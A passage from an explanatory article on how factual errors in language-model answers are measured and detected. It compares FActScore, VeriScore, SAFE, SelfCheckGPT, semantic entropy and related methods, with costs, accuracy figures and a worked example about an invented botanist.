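| Wrong verdicts | 24 | 15 |
| Measured precision | 60% | 67% |
| Error in the average | none | 7 points |
| F1 for unsupported claims | 70 | 79 |

Verifier A gets the average exactly right even though almost a quarter of its verdicts are wrong, because its false acceptances and false rejections cancel out. Verifier B makes far fewer mistakes, but most of them are false acceptances, so its average is too high. The real verifiers were probably close to this. The score for flagging every claim implies that about 41% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies were unsupported. If that is right, the published averages and F1 scores imply that roughly 24% of combined LLaMA's verdicts were wrong, compared with roughly 15% for ChatGPT with retrieval.

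Verifier A may do well enough for ranking models, but B is better for editing an answer. Deleting every claim that A flags would remove 12 true claims and leave 12 false ones among the remaining 60, so the edited text would be 80% accurate. Deleting every claim that B flags would remove only 4 true claims and leave the text 84% accurate.

Claim-by-claim verdicts can help an editor if they are correct. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT use retrieved passages to correct faulty sentences in biographies it had written, and compared the words it added with those that human editors had added. The overlap rose from 16.8 to 28.3 out of 100 when ChatGPT also received the list of claims and the verdict on each. People made those verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain with a verifier that is wrong 15% or 24% of the time.

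Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by ChatGPT with retrieval. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages neither supported nor contradicted the claim directly. In another 17%, irrelevant passages misled ChatGPT, which gave the correct verdict when given only the relevant passage. Replacing the search program with either of two alternatives made almost no difference. Retrieval is difficult because checking some claims requires the whole page. For example, to reject a claim that an actor appeared in a certain film, a checker may have to read the entire page and notice that the film isn't there.

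### Why errors cancel for one system and not for another

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when the two kinds of error cancel. They write about whole answers that a model marks correct or incorrect, but the algebra is the same for claims. Let *a* be the share of false claims that the verifier accepts, and *r* the share of true claims that it rejects. Then, on average:

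measured precision = true precision × (1 − *r*) + (1 − true precision) × *a*

The measured score equals true precision only when true precision is *a* ÷ (*a* + *r*), which is 75% if *a* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.1. Below that point the score is too high, because there are many false claims to accept by mistake, and above it the score is too low.

Verifier A has error rates of 0.3 and 0.2, so its errors cancel only when the true precision is 60%, as in the example. It would score a system with a true precision of 90% at 75%, and one with a true precision of 30% at 45%. These scores rank the two systems correctly but halve the gap between them.

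This partly explains why combined LLaMA's estimate was nearly exact for ChatGPT but 9.9 points too low for the more accurate PerplexityAI. However, with verifier A's error rates, InstructGPT would have scored about 51%, and combined LLaMA gave it 41.1%. The error rates must therefore also have differed between systems, which is plausible given how differently the systems wrote.

If the two rates are known, the formula also works in reverse:

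true precision = (measured precision − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *r*)

Lee and colleagues estimate the error rates from a sample that people have also labelled, and show how to calculate a margin of error. In one of their scenarios, about 200 labelled examples give an interval narrower than ten percentage points. For FActScore, the labelled claims would need to come from the system being scored, or at least from one on which the verifier makes errors at the same rates. The correction applies only to the average and does not fix wrong verdicts on individual claims.

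### FActScore with open models

The original software needs commercial models from OpenAI, and the first LLaMA weights are no longer easy to obtain. Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt it as *OpenFActScore*, which can use any model on the sharing site Hugging Face to split answers or check claims. They tested four open models as verifiers on the 2023 human data. Google's Gemma came closest overall, with scores 6.3 points too high for InstructGPT, 1.7 too high for ChatGPT and 4.2 too low for PerplexityAI. Those gaps add up to 12.2 points, about the same as for combined LLaMA (11.7) and ChatGPT with retrieval (12.7). Olmo, a model whose training data is also public, was far too lenient as a verifier and gave InstructGPT 67.1% instead of 42.5%. But it split answers well, so the final version uses Olmo for splitting and Gemma for checking.

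Lage and Ostermann then scored biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from ten models, and compared the results with those from the two original versions. The correlation was above 0.99 in both cases, but the scores were very different. GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1% with the version that uses ChatGPT as verifier, 59.9% with the one that uses combined LLaMA, and 50.1% with OpenFActScore. The ranking also varied slightly. ChatGPT scored half a point higher than GPT-4 with combined LLaMA, while GPT-4 ranked first with the other two.

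No human had checked these biographies, so it is unknown which score is most accurate. Gemma is unlikely to have caused the low OpenFActScore results, because its errors on the 2023 data were small. Olmo's splitting may be the cause, since the test of Gemma used claims that people had already corrected. A FActScore is hard to interpret without knowing which models produced it, and two scores are comparable only if the same software produced both.

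Researchers still use the method with newer verifiers. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training models entirely on synthetic text, uses the model DeepSeek-V3 to split answers into claims and check them against the text of the Wikipedia article. The model labels each claim Supported, Contradicted or Inconclusive. As before, only Supported claims raise the score, but the extra label separates claims that the article contradicts from those it doesn't settle. The error figures from 2023 don't measure this version's accuracy.

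### What Wikipedia leaves out

Min and colleagues searched the web for evidence for 30 unsupported claims from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people, to see how often true claims are marked unsupported because Wikipedia doesn't contain them. They found support for three, including the claim that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which Google Books lists but Wikipedia did not mention.

In 2026, Amatya and colleagues found a much larger gap when they used one verifier to check the same biographies against web search results and against each person's Wikipedia article. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, precision was 0.35 with web evidence and 0.14 with Wikipedia. Across all the models they tested, the Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported.

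By the earlier test's measure, roughly three in ten of the Llama claims that failed against Wikipedia passed against the web, compared with one in ten in 2023. The methods differ a good deal, though. People checked the claims in 2023, whereas Amatya and colleagues used a program that retrieves passages from 25-word stretches of the article, and their human audit found errors in its verdicts. Some of the claims that failed against Wikipedia may well have been supported by a passage in the article that the program didn't retrieve.

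## What changes when the evidence comes from web search?

Even for a biography, the fact that settles a claim may not be on the person's own Wikipedia page, as with Zamfir Arbore's newspaper work. Many other questions have no obvious page to check. Song and colleagues wanted VeriScore to handle answers to history questions, plain-language explanations and continuations of recent non-fiction books. One such answer claimed that medieval travellers and crusaders depended on established infrastructure for clean water. Evidence for that could be in an article about crusades, roads, monasteries or wells, and a search engine lets a program look in all of them instead of having to guess which one to open.

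### One claim, step by step

In the Marta Ilves example, the claim that she won the 1987 Lindgren Medal is false. A search-based checker might handle it like this:

1. A model turns the claim into a query, such as "Marta Ilves Lindgren Medal 1987".
2. The search engine returns ten results, each with a title, a link and a snippet (a short extract from the page). One snippet describes Ilves as an expert on Baltic mosses. Another comes from a list of medal winners but breaks off at 1985.
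3. A model reads the results and chooses between giving a verdict and searching again. It searches for "Lindgren Medal winners 1986 1987 1988".
4. A new snippet names a Finnish botanist as the 1987 winner, and the verifier marks the claim unsupported.

*DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that search the web, includes instructions for the third step. The model receives the claim, a list of questions that would settle it and a history of earlier searches. If it searches again, the new query must keep key details such as the time, place and people.

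Stopping after the first search would have produced the same verdict here, although nothing had yet contradicted the claim. The second search matters more when a claim is true. If the first search for Ilves's birth year finds nothing useful, stopping there means rejecting a true claim.

### SAFE: five searches per claim

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches Google several times for each claim. According to *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), after SAFE splits and clarifies the claims, a model writes a query, reads the results, and writes another query using all the earlier queries and results. It does this a fixed number of times, five by default, and then a model gives the verdict. On this description, SAFE runs all five searches even when the first one finds enough evidence for a verdict.

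*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this process took 28.7 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer when the steps ran one after another. The paper also compares verdicts from SAFE and FActScore with human ones on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access labelled each claim, and the majority vote served as the correct label. SAFE agreed with it on 84.5% of claims and FActScore on 70.0%. Some of FActScore's disagreements arise because it tests whether Wikipedia supports a claim, while the human labellers could use any website.

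Zhao and colleagues' own method, BAFE, performed best in the test. It first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page, then runs a single Google search for each claim that fails. BAFE agreed with the human labels on 89.3% of claims, cost $0.07 per answer, and took about seven minutes per answer. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia pages give the verifier more context than search snippets do, and they noticed that SAFE's repeated searches often returned duplicate results. But Wikipedia covers biographies best, so BAFE's advantage could be smaller on other questions.

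### VeriScore: one search per claim

VeriScore enters the claim itself into Google instead of writing a query, collects up to ten titles and snippets, and asks a model for a verdict. A claim is supported only if the results support every part of it. It is contradicted if a result contradicts any part, and inconclusive if there is some part that the results neither support nor contradict, or about which they disagree.

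Song and colleagues had three annotators apply these labels to 320 claims, using the search results that the program had collected.

| Label | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 55% |
| Contradicted | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive, some part left open | 40% |
| Inconclusive, results conflict | 2.2% |

Search results contradicted only nine of the 144 claims they did not support. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore merges the last three labels into "unsupported". That verdict therefore usually means one search found nothing decisive, which is weak evidence that the model made something up.

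The first search result helped settle a claim 35.6% of the time, and the tenth only 13.3%. Reading further down the list therefore adds little, and a better query or a fuller page is more likely to help.

### The cost of checking, and two ways to reduce it

According to *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), a typical answer has 14 sentences and 23 claims. To check it, VeriScore calls a model 14 times to extract the claims, searches 23 times, and calls a model 23 more times for verdicts. These 60 calls take about 100 seconds. VeriScore can also be expensive with commercial models. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 on checking 400 answers, about $2.60 each, before they trained smaller open models to do the work.

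A wait of 100 seconds is acceptable for checking one important answer, but it is a serious obstacle in training, where a program may have to score a huge number of answers. Scoring 100,000 answers one at a time would take almost four months.

VeriFastScore replaces the separate model calls with a single one. It searches for each sentence of the answer instead of each claim, so it can collect evidence before extracting any claims. It then gives the full answer and all the snippets, about 186 on average, to a small Llama model. Rajendhran and colleagues trained this model on VeriScore's output to list the claims and their verdicts together. Training was necessary because GPT-4o, given only a few examples, found no checkable claims in about 29% of the test cases.

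VeriFastScore took an average of 23.0 seconds, compared with 104.4 for VeriScore. The reported speed-up is 6.6-fold, but these averages imply about 4.5. The two programs' scores had a correlation of 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for the averages of 12 language models. They agreed less on single claims. VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, gave a different verdict on 17.6%, and missed 15%. The correlations and percentages measure agreement between the programs, not how often either is right, and VeriFastScore may have learned some of VeriScore's mistakes.

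FaStFact, the method of Wan and colleagues, reduces searching by first having the model that extracts the claims label each one from memory. It accepts a label if it is definite, such as "supported" or "non-supported", and the model gave it a probability above a set threshold. For the remaining claims, it searches the web and downloads whole pages, which average about 7,000 words, compared with 24 for a search-result snippet. A word-matching program then picks the most relevant passages for the verifier.

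Checking an answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims would take roughly the following work under each design. The SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact rows use Wan and colleagues' formulas. The FaStFact row is for the case where the model reads the whole answer at once and is unsure about ten claims.

| Method | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, five searches per claim | 198 | 115 |
| VeriScore | 37 | 23 |
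| VeriFastScore | 1 | 14 |
| FaStFact | 11 | 10 |

A call that includes long passages uses more tokens (fragments of text) than one with a few snippets. Even so, in Wan and colleagues' tests, FaStFact still used only 5,615 tokens per answer, compared with 22,848 for VeriScore and 49,622 for SAFE. An older system, FacTool, used only 4,480, but its scores were the furthest from the human ones.

Those tests covered 400 answers, and the score combined factual precision with a measure of how many claims the answer contained. The average score was 0.780 with FaStFact, 0.899 with VeriScore and 0.960 with SAFE, compared with a human reference of 0.792. The comparison favours FaStFact because the annotators produced the reference by correcting FaStFact's output, so any mistake they overlooked stayed in the reference.

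The close average also hides larger errors. FaStFact scored the biographies at 0.677 when the reference was 0.522, and it scored the other four groups of answers too low, so the errors partly cancelled, as they did with FActScore.

The biography score may be high because FaStFact relies on the model's memory when the model is confident. *SAGE* (2025) found a similar problem with short answers. GPT-3.5 judged 81% of its own answers to one set of questions correct without evidence, but only 64% when it could search. Comparing the answers with reference answers gave a score of 0.63, so the judgment without evidence was much too generous. A confidence check is riskiest when the same model writes and checks the answer, because a misconception from training can then pass without a search.

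*EAVer* (2026) also uses the model's confidence to decide when to search, but it groups the claims by subject first. All the claims about Marta Ilves would go in one group and those about her book in another. If the model is highly confident about every claim in a group, it gives the verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches once for the group and uses the results for all the claims in it, with a limit of eight searches per answer. Grouping reduces the number of searches, but a search that suits most of a group may miss the page needed for one unusual claim.

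### Checking research reports

AI systems can now search the web at length and write reports that combine many technical papers. A sentence in such a report may compare several studies, so a single snippet is unlikely to show whether it is true. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepFactEval, which is designed for these reports and spends far more effort on each claim.

The program first reads the whole report to work out what the sentence means in context. It then writes several different queries, retrieves the documents and summarises each one. Because a summary can leave out important details, the program also writes follow-up questions about each document, such as which patients a trial included. If it decides the evidence is insufficient, it starts another round of searches, as long as its budget allows. Finally, it gives a verdict with a written explanation,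 passing the sentence only if every part of it passes.

On the researchers' own benchmark, DeepFactEval's accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 55.9% for SAFE and 52.5% for VeriScore, both run on the same GPT-4.1 model. DeepFactEval cost $1.16 per claim because the model read more than half a million tokens each time. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%. At those rates, checking a report with 200 claims would cost $232 individually or $42 in groups.

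More searching doesn't by itself make a checker more accurate. Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-Researcher, a general research program, as a checker. A larger search budget raised its cost from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim, but its accuracy fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%. They say such programs make errors because they accept sources that discuss the right topic but don't support the exact claim. DeepFactEval's follow-up questions are meant to address that problem.

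### Where web evidence fails

Snippets are often too short to settle a claim. Wan and colleagues give the example of a claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% a year from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore retrieved snippets with growth rates for other periods and judged the evidence insufficient. FaStFact found a page with annual sales, which rose from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015. Growth slowed from 59% to 14% a year over that time, so the verifier rejected the claim. Growth averaged about 37% a year, so the claim is also wrong if "27% annually" means an average.

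Reading whole pages doesn't solve the problem when the evidence is spread over several sources. Song and colleagues describe a claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No snippet mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era, and even after a long search themselves, they found nothing that confirmed or refuted the claim. Other claims summarise a person's achievements or a historical trend, so a checker would have to combine evidence from many documents.

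A longer page can also contain more mistakes. Eight of the ten passages that FaStFact retrieved for the smartphone claim came from one page of statistics. That page gives 2023 shipments as 43 billion smartphones, but its table lists sales of 1.34 billion for that year. FaStFact reached the right verdict on the growth claim, but a checker that used this page for a claim about 2023 could accept a number more than thirty times too high.

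Search results that agree may all come from one source. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reported in 1988 that Ilves had won the Lindgren Medal, and four websites copied the sentence. A search would then return five supporting results, all based on one mistake. Text written by language models could make this worse. If a chatbot invents the award in a biography of Ilves and somebody publishes it, a later search may return that biography as evidence that Ilves won the medal.

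Comparing the verifier with human annotators doesn't always reveal errors caused by false web pages. In Song and colleagues' study, the annotators judged claims from the same search results as the verifier. A false page would mislead both, and their agreement would still be high. Zhao and colleagues' annotators could search freely, so they had a better chance of noticing a bad source, though they could still find the same mistake copied on other pages.

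Search results can also be out of date. If a museum reopened this morning, most pages will still describe it as closed, and a verifier may reject a true claim about the reopening. An outdated claim can pass for the same reason. The same answer may therefore score differently from month to month, so a fair comparison of two models needs searches from around the same time.

The web contains no useful evidence on some subjects. For example, the only count of the moss species that Ilves described might be in a printed catalogue in Tartu. Wan and colleagues note that evidence may also be behind a paywall. Huang and colleagues note that their program can't settle questions that the scientific literature doesn't address or on which it is divided. FaStFact's verifier labels claims with too little evidence separately from refuted ones, so an editor knows to keep looking for evidence instead of deleting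 those claims.

### OpenAI's published error rates

Developers report some factual error rates in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. The news site Aigazine, summarising OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, reports that an AI grader with web access checked answers to thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error |
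|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

When the rates are this low, the grader's mistakes can greatly affect them. If it wrongly fails one true claim in 200 and misses 30% of the false ones, a measured rate of 0.8% would correspond to an actual rate of about 0.4%, and most of the claims it flagged would be true. The grader's error rates may also differ between models, as FActScore's did, so a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point between two models could come partly from the grader.

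If the answering model can also search the web, it may rely on the same faulty page as the grader. The grader will then mark the false claim as supported.

Some announcements give only a relative improvement. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, which collects companies' claims, reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on OpenAI's own set of high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. That could be a drop from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%, which would mean very different risks for a patient or a lawyer.

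Comparing figures from different cards is also risky. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that its results for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch.

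## Do a model's repeated answers reveal what it made up?

Repeated sampling can test claims that a web search can't settle, such as how many moss species Marta Ilves described. Manakul and colleagues based their method, SelfCheckGPT, on the premise that invented details vary more from reply to reply than facts the model learned well.

The premise comes from how a model chooses its next word. After "Lionel Messi is a", the word "footballer" gets most of the probability, because the training text contains so much about him. After "John Smith is a", many professions share the probability. The model still picks one, and it may pick another next time.

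### From twenty replies to one score

The program first collects the answer it will check. It sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to 0 so that the model gives its most likely answer. It then sends the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1, where less likely words sometimes appear.

In the most accurate version, a language model reads one sentence of the answer next to one of the 20 replies and decides whether the reply supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1, and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the mean over all the replies:

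score = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₂₀) ÷ 20

Here *x*₁ is the result for the first reply, *x*₂ for the second, and so on. A score near 0 means almost every reply supports the sentence, and a score near 1 means almost none does.

SelfCheckGPT scores whole sentences, but the same formula also works on single claims. The example below uses invented counts to score four of the Ilves claims.

| Claim | Status | Yes | No | Other | Score |
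|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta Ilves was a botanist | true | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| She described 14 species of moss | true | 7 | 13 | 0 | 0.65 |
| She won the 1987 Lindgren Medal | fabricated | 2 | 17 | 1 | 0.875 |
| *Mosses of the Baltic* appeared in 1974 | fabricated | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0.10 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the program correctly flags the medal. It also flags the moss count, which is true but missing from most of the replies, and it passes the false publication date because the model repeats it almost every time.

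### The 2023 experiment

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is long out of date. They had it write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and avoided very obscure subjects. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found 40% badly inaccurate, 33% slightly inaccurate and 27% accurate. In 32 of the passages, every sentence was badly inaccurate.

The researchers compared five ways of measuring agreement between a sentence and the replies:

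- **BERTScore** finds the most similar sentence in each reply and measures how close the two are.
- **Question answering** turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions and tests whether the replies lead to the same answers as the original.
- **Rarest word** counts words across the replies and judges a sentence by its least common one. "Lindgren" would give the medal away.
- **Contradiction** uses a small model trained to recognise when one text contradicts another.
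- **Prompt** is the yes-or-no question described above.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for three tasks. The task in the middle column is to find badly inaccurate sentences, excluding the 32 passages that were wrong throughout.

| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding badly inaccurate ones, harder set | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flagging | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 |
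| GPT-3's average word probability | 83.21 | 38.89 | 53.97 |
| GPT-3's least likely word | 87.51 | 35.88 | 50.46 |
| BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 44.23 |
| Question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 | 48.14 |
| Rarest word | 85.63 | 41.04 | 58.47 |
| Contradiction | 92.50 | 45.17 | 66.08 |
| Prompt | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 |

Random flagging already scores well on the first task, and the prompt version closes about three quarters of the gap between that score and a perfect 100. Using GPT-3's average word probability closes 38% of the gap and requires no extra replies. On the harder set, the prompt version closes only a third of the gap between random flagging and a perfect score.

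The harder set is closer to how people would use a detector today, since modern models rarely get an entire passage wrong. Outside evidence also helped more on this set. When the researchers replaced the 20 replies with the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article, the prompt version's score rose from 53.19 to 65.26 on the harder set but barely changed on the first task (93.59).

Word probabilities take little computation to obtain, but many commercial models don't provide them. The researchers instead used another model, LLaMA, to estimate how likely each word in GPT-3's text was. LLaMA's average word probability scored 75.43 on the first task, barely above chance.

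The prompt version takes a lot of computation. Passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one takes 20 extra replies and about 160 comparisons. Fewer replies may be enough, since using four instead of 20 lowered the correlation between the program's passage scores and the human ones only from 0.78 to 0.76. The contradiction version does its comparisons with a much smaller model and is nearly as accurate on two of the three tasks, so Manakul and colleagues suggest it may be the most practical choice.

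### Semantic entropy

A program that compares wording may treat "She won the Lindgren Medal" and "The Lindgren Medal went to Ilves" as different answers, even though they state the same fact. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) deal with this by measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of words.

The program samples several answers to one question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

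semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose the program asks the model ten times which prize Ilves won in 1987. Four answers name the Lindgren Medal in various wordings, three name a state prize and three name a university award. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.09. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed.

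Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They describe these as a subset of hallucinations, so they don't claim that the method detects every hallucination.

A long answer makes several claims, so it cannot be grouped by a single meaning. The long-form version therefore splits the answer into claims, has a model write questions that each claim would answer, samples several replies to each question, and measures the semantic entropy of the replies.

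### Which choices matter?

Bouchard and colleagues compared several ways of scoring individual claims in answers from five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. One set of answers was biographies, and the other covered science and geography. For most methods, they sampled ten more replies to each prompt.

The simplest method compares a claim with each full reply. A small model estimates the probability that the reply implies the claim, and the program averages the ten estimates. A graph-based method also splits the replies into claims and links each claim to every reply that implies it. It classes claims as reliable if they are central to the resulting network. The question-based methods work like the long-form version of semantic entropy.

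The results below use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 however many of the claims are wrong, so AUROC is easier to interpret than the area under the precision-recall curve. The last column assumes 25 claims per answer and one question per claim.

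| Method, best version of each | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra model outputs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against full replies | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Graph of claims and replies | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
| Questions about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |

The simplest method was the best or within 0.01 of the best in every test. Building a graph barely improved the results, and the question-based methods took the most computation and performed worst. Bouchard and colleagues note that Farquhar and colleagues got better results from questions, using units that each contained several atomic claims. Very small claims often lead to bad questions, as in the example of Katherine Ryan's profession.

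Going beyond five replies brought negligible gains. Scoring claims also worked better than scoring sentences, where the best AUROC in any test was 0.716.

The program must also handle replies that neither support nor contradict a claim because they don't mention its subject. For all five models and both sets of answers, scoring a claim only by the support it gets, so that these replies count against it, worked better than ignoring them or counting them in its favour. This suggests that details most replies leave out are more likely to be false, though some, like Ilves's moss count, are true.

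With an AUROC of 0.80, the method still ranks a true claim and a fabricated one in the wrong order one time in five. Some of these apparent mistakes may be labeling errors, because Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia, which doesn't cover every true claim.

The scores can also be used to delete an answer's least consistent claims. Removing the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, that means deleting about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones, which is more than a third.

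The scores are better for ranking claims than for estimating how likely each one is to be true. For most methods, the score differed from the actual share of correct claims by more than ten percentage points on average.

### Checking connected facts

Several methods represent an answer as a graph of facts. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) extracts triples, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure), from both the answer and the sampled replies. It then gives each triple in the answer its own score, so it can flag the Lindgren Medal without flagging the rest of the sentence.

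Other methods also use the links between facts. *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (2024) connects the triples in a graph so that checking one can take the others into account. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced HRKG-HD in *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs*. Like TriQua, it adds qualifiers such as dates to the triples. It then follows chains of links between facts that may be far apart in the text.

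This could help with the false story that the Forestry Institute dismissed Ilves because of her 1980 pamphlet. If other replies dated the dismissal to 1976, a graph with both dates would show that the pamphlet came too late to cause it.

Li and colleagues also built a benchmark of long answers with complicated links between facts, and they report that HRKG-HD outperformed existing methods across various models. Bouchard and colleagues' results don't show whether such links help, because their graphs only recorded which replies implied which claims. HRKG-HD uses no outside evidence, so it could still miss a false date that is consistent with everything else the model writes.

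### Errors that the model repeats

The publication date in the Ilves example is a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model repeats, with the same meaning, each time someone samples it. The training text might contain the wrong year, for instance. In that case, comparing 200 replies would be no more likely to reveal the error than comparing 20.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these errors with short questions about science and trivia. They called an error self-consistent only if a model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

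Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample. The number of errors repeated across samples stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these accounted for a growing share of all errors. If this trend continues, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of mistakes as models improve. However, the models they tested all date from 2024, and they did not test long answers.

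They then measured how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two sets of questions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict errors from a model's internal numerical states.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average word probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
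| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Among the methods that needed no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that varied between answers and the worst at detecting errors the model repeated consistently. Repeated errors have almost no entropy, while correct answers sometimes vary a little. Semantic entropy therefore rated the repeated errors as more likely to be correct, and often scored below chance on them.

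Some of this failure is inevitable, since the researchers selected errors that the model repeated across samples and then tested a method that measures agreement between samples. But word probabilities and probes, which don't compare samples, also did worse on these errors.

### How common are they?

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) counted repeated errors in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which start with hidden words and fill them in over many steps. The other two, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, write from left to right like most chatbots. The researchers asked each model each short factual question three times and counted an error as repeated if at least two of the three wrong answers matched.

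| Models | Repeated share, matching by shared words | Repeated share, matching by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA and Dream | 16–77% | 7–44% |
| Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 | 59–77% | 23–56% |

The share depends heavily on how the program decides that two answers match. It would presumably be lower under Tan and colleagues' definition, which requires 16 matching answers instead of two. Three samples is also a small number. When Darshan and colleagues collected 18 answers per question from LLaDA, about a fifth of the errors changed category.

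Even so, repeated errors are clearly not rare in these models. They were also harder to detect when the researchers replaced the agreement score with other measures of how much the full replies differed. The gap in AUROC shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set.

The subject of the question also matters. Ganesh and colleagues varied the prompt and found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, stayed the same. On Med-HALT, a medical test, a much larger share of the answers changed. A consistency check may therefore be more useful for obscure medical details than for widely repeated myths.

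Their conclusion that existing techniques detect consistency, not correctness, is a little too strong for SelfCheckGPT. They adapted the method to multiple-choice questions and compared its average scores across 16 models. The scores for right and wrong answers differed significantly on two of the three main tests. On one of those two, Wiki-FACTOR, the evidence that the scores tracked correctness was stronger than the evidence that they tracked consistency.

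### Would a second model help?

A different model may not make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer to only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. If the same held for Ilves's book, a second model would probably not repeat 1974, and the disagreement would reveal that something was wrong.

Sampling many replies from two models takes a lot of computation, so Tan and colleagues had the second model read the answer once and trained a probe on its internal states. They then combined this probe's score with the score from the first model's probe. This improved detection of self-consistent errors for every model they tested, including when they trained the probes on one of two question sets and tested them on the other.

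Much of the benefit may come from using a larger model. On science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. Adding Qwen2.5-72B raised it to 0.869, but the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's probe, so that gain came entirely from the larger model.

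Researchers also need to be able to read the second model's internal states, and the probes need training examples with known errors. Two models are not fully independent either, since they may have learned from the same websites. The 9.6% overlap comes from science and trivia questions and could well be higher for popular misconceptions.

### True statements that vary

Variation doesn't prove fabrication either. Many questions have several correct answers, and a long answer has room for only some of the true details. If Ilves studied mosses, taught in Tartu and edited a journal, one biography may mention the teaching and another the journal. A program that treats a claim's absence from other answers as evidence against it will flag both details as suspicious, even though they are true.

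A model can also be right by luck. Ganesh and colleagues report accuracies of 25–30% on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, but the models consistently gave the correct answer to only 15–20% of the questions. On the other questions they got right, reordering the options or examples could change the answer. A detector that flags such an answer correctly detects the model's uncertainty but still flags a true statement.

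Ambiguous questions can also make answers vary, and a benchmark may count reasonable replies to them as errors. One question in Darshan and colleagues' data asks who composed "Hello", a title that many songs share, but the only accepted answer is the Japanese songwriter Masaharu Fukuyama. Qwen2.5 answered "Bruno Mars", "a covered pop song" and "various songs", and the researchers give these answers as an example of an error that varies. Another question asks for the religion of St George's Cathedral without specifying which one. Llama 3.1 replied all three times that there are several such cathedrals and that it couldn't determine the answer, and the researchers count this as a repeated error.

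## Can a model correct its own fabrications by answering check questions?

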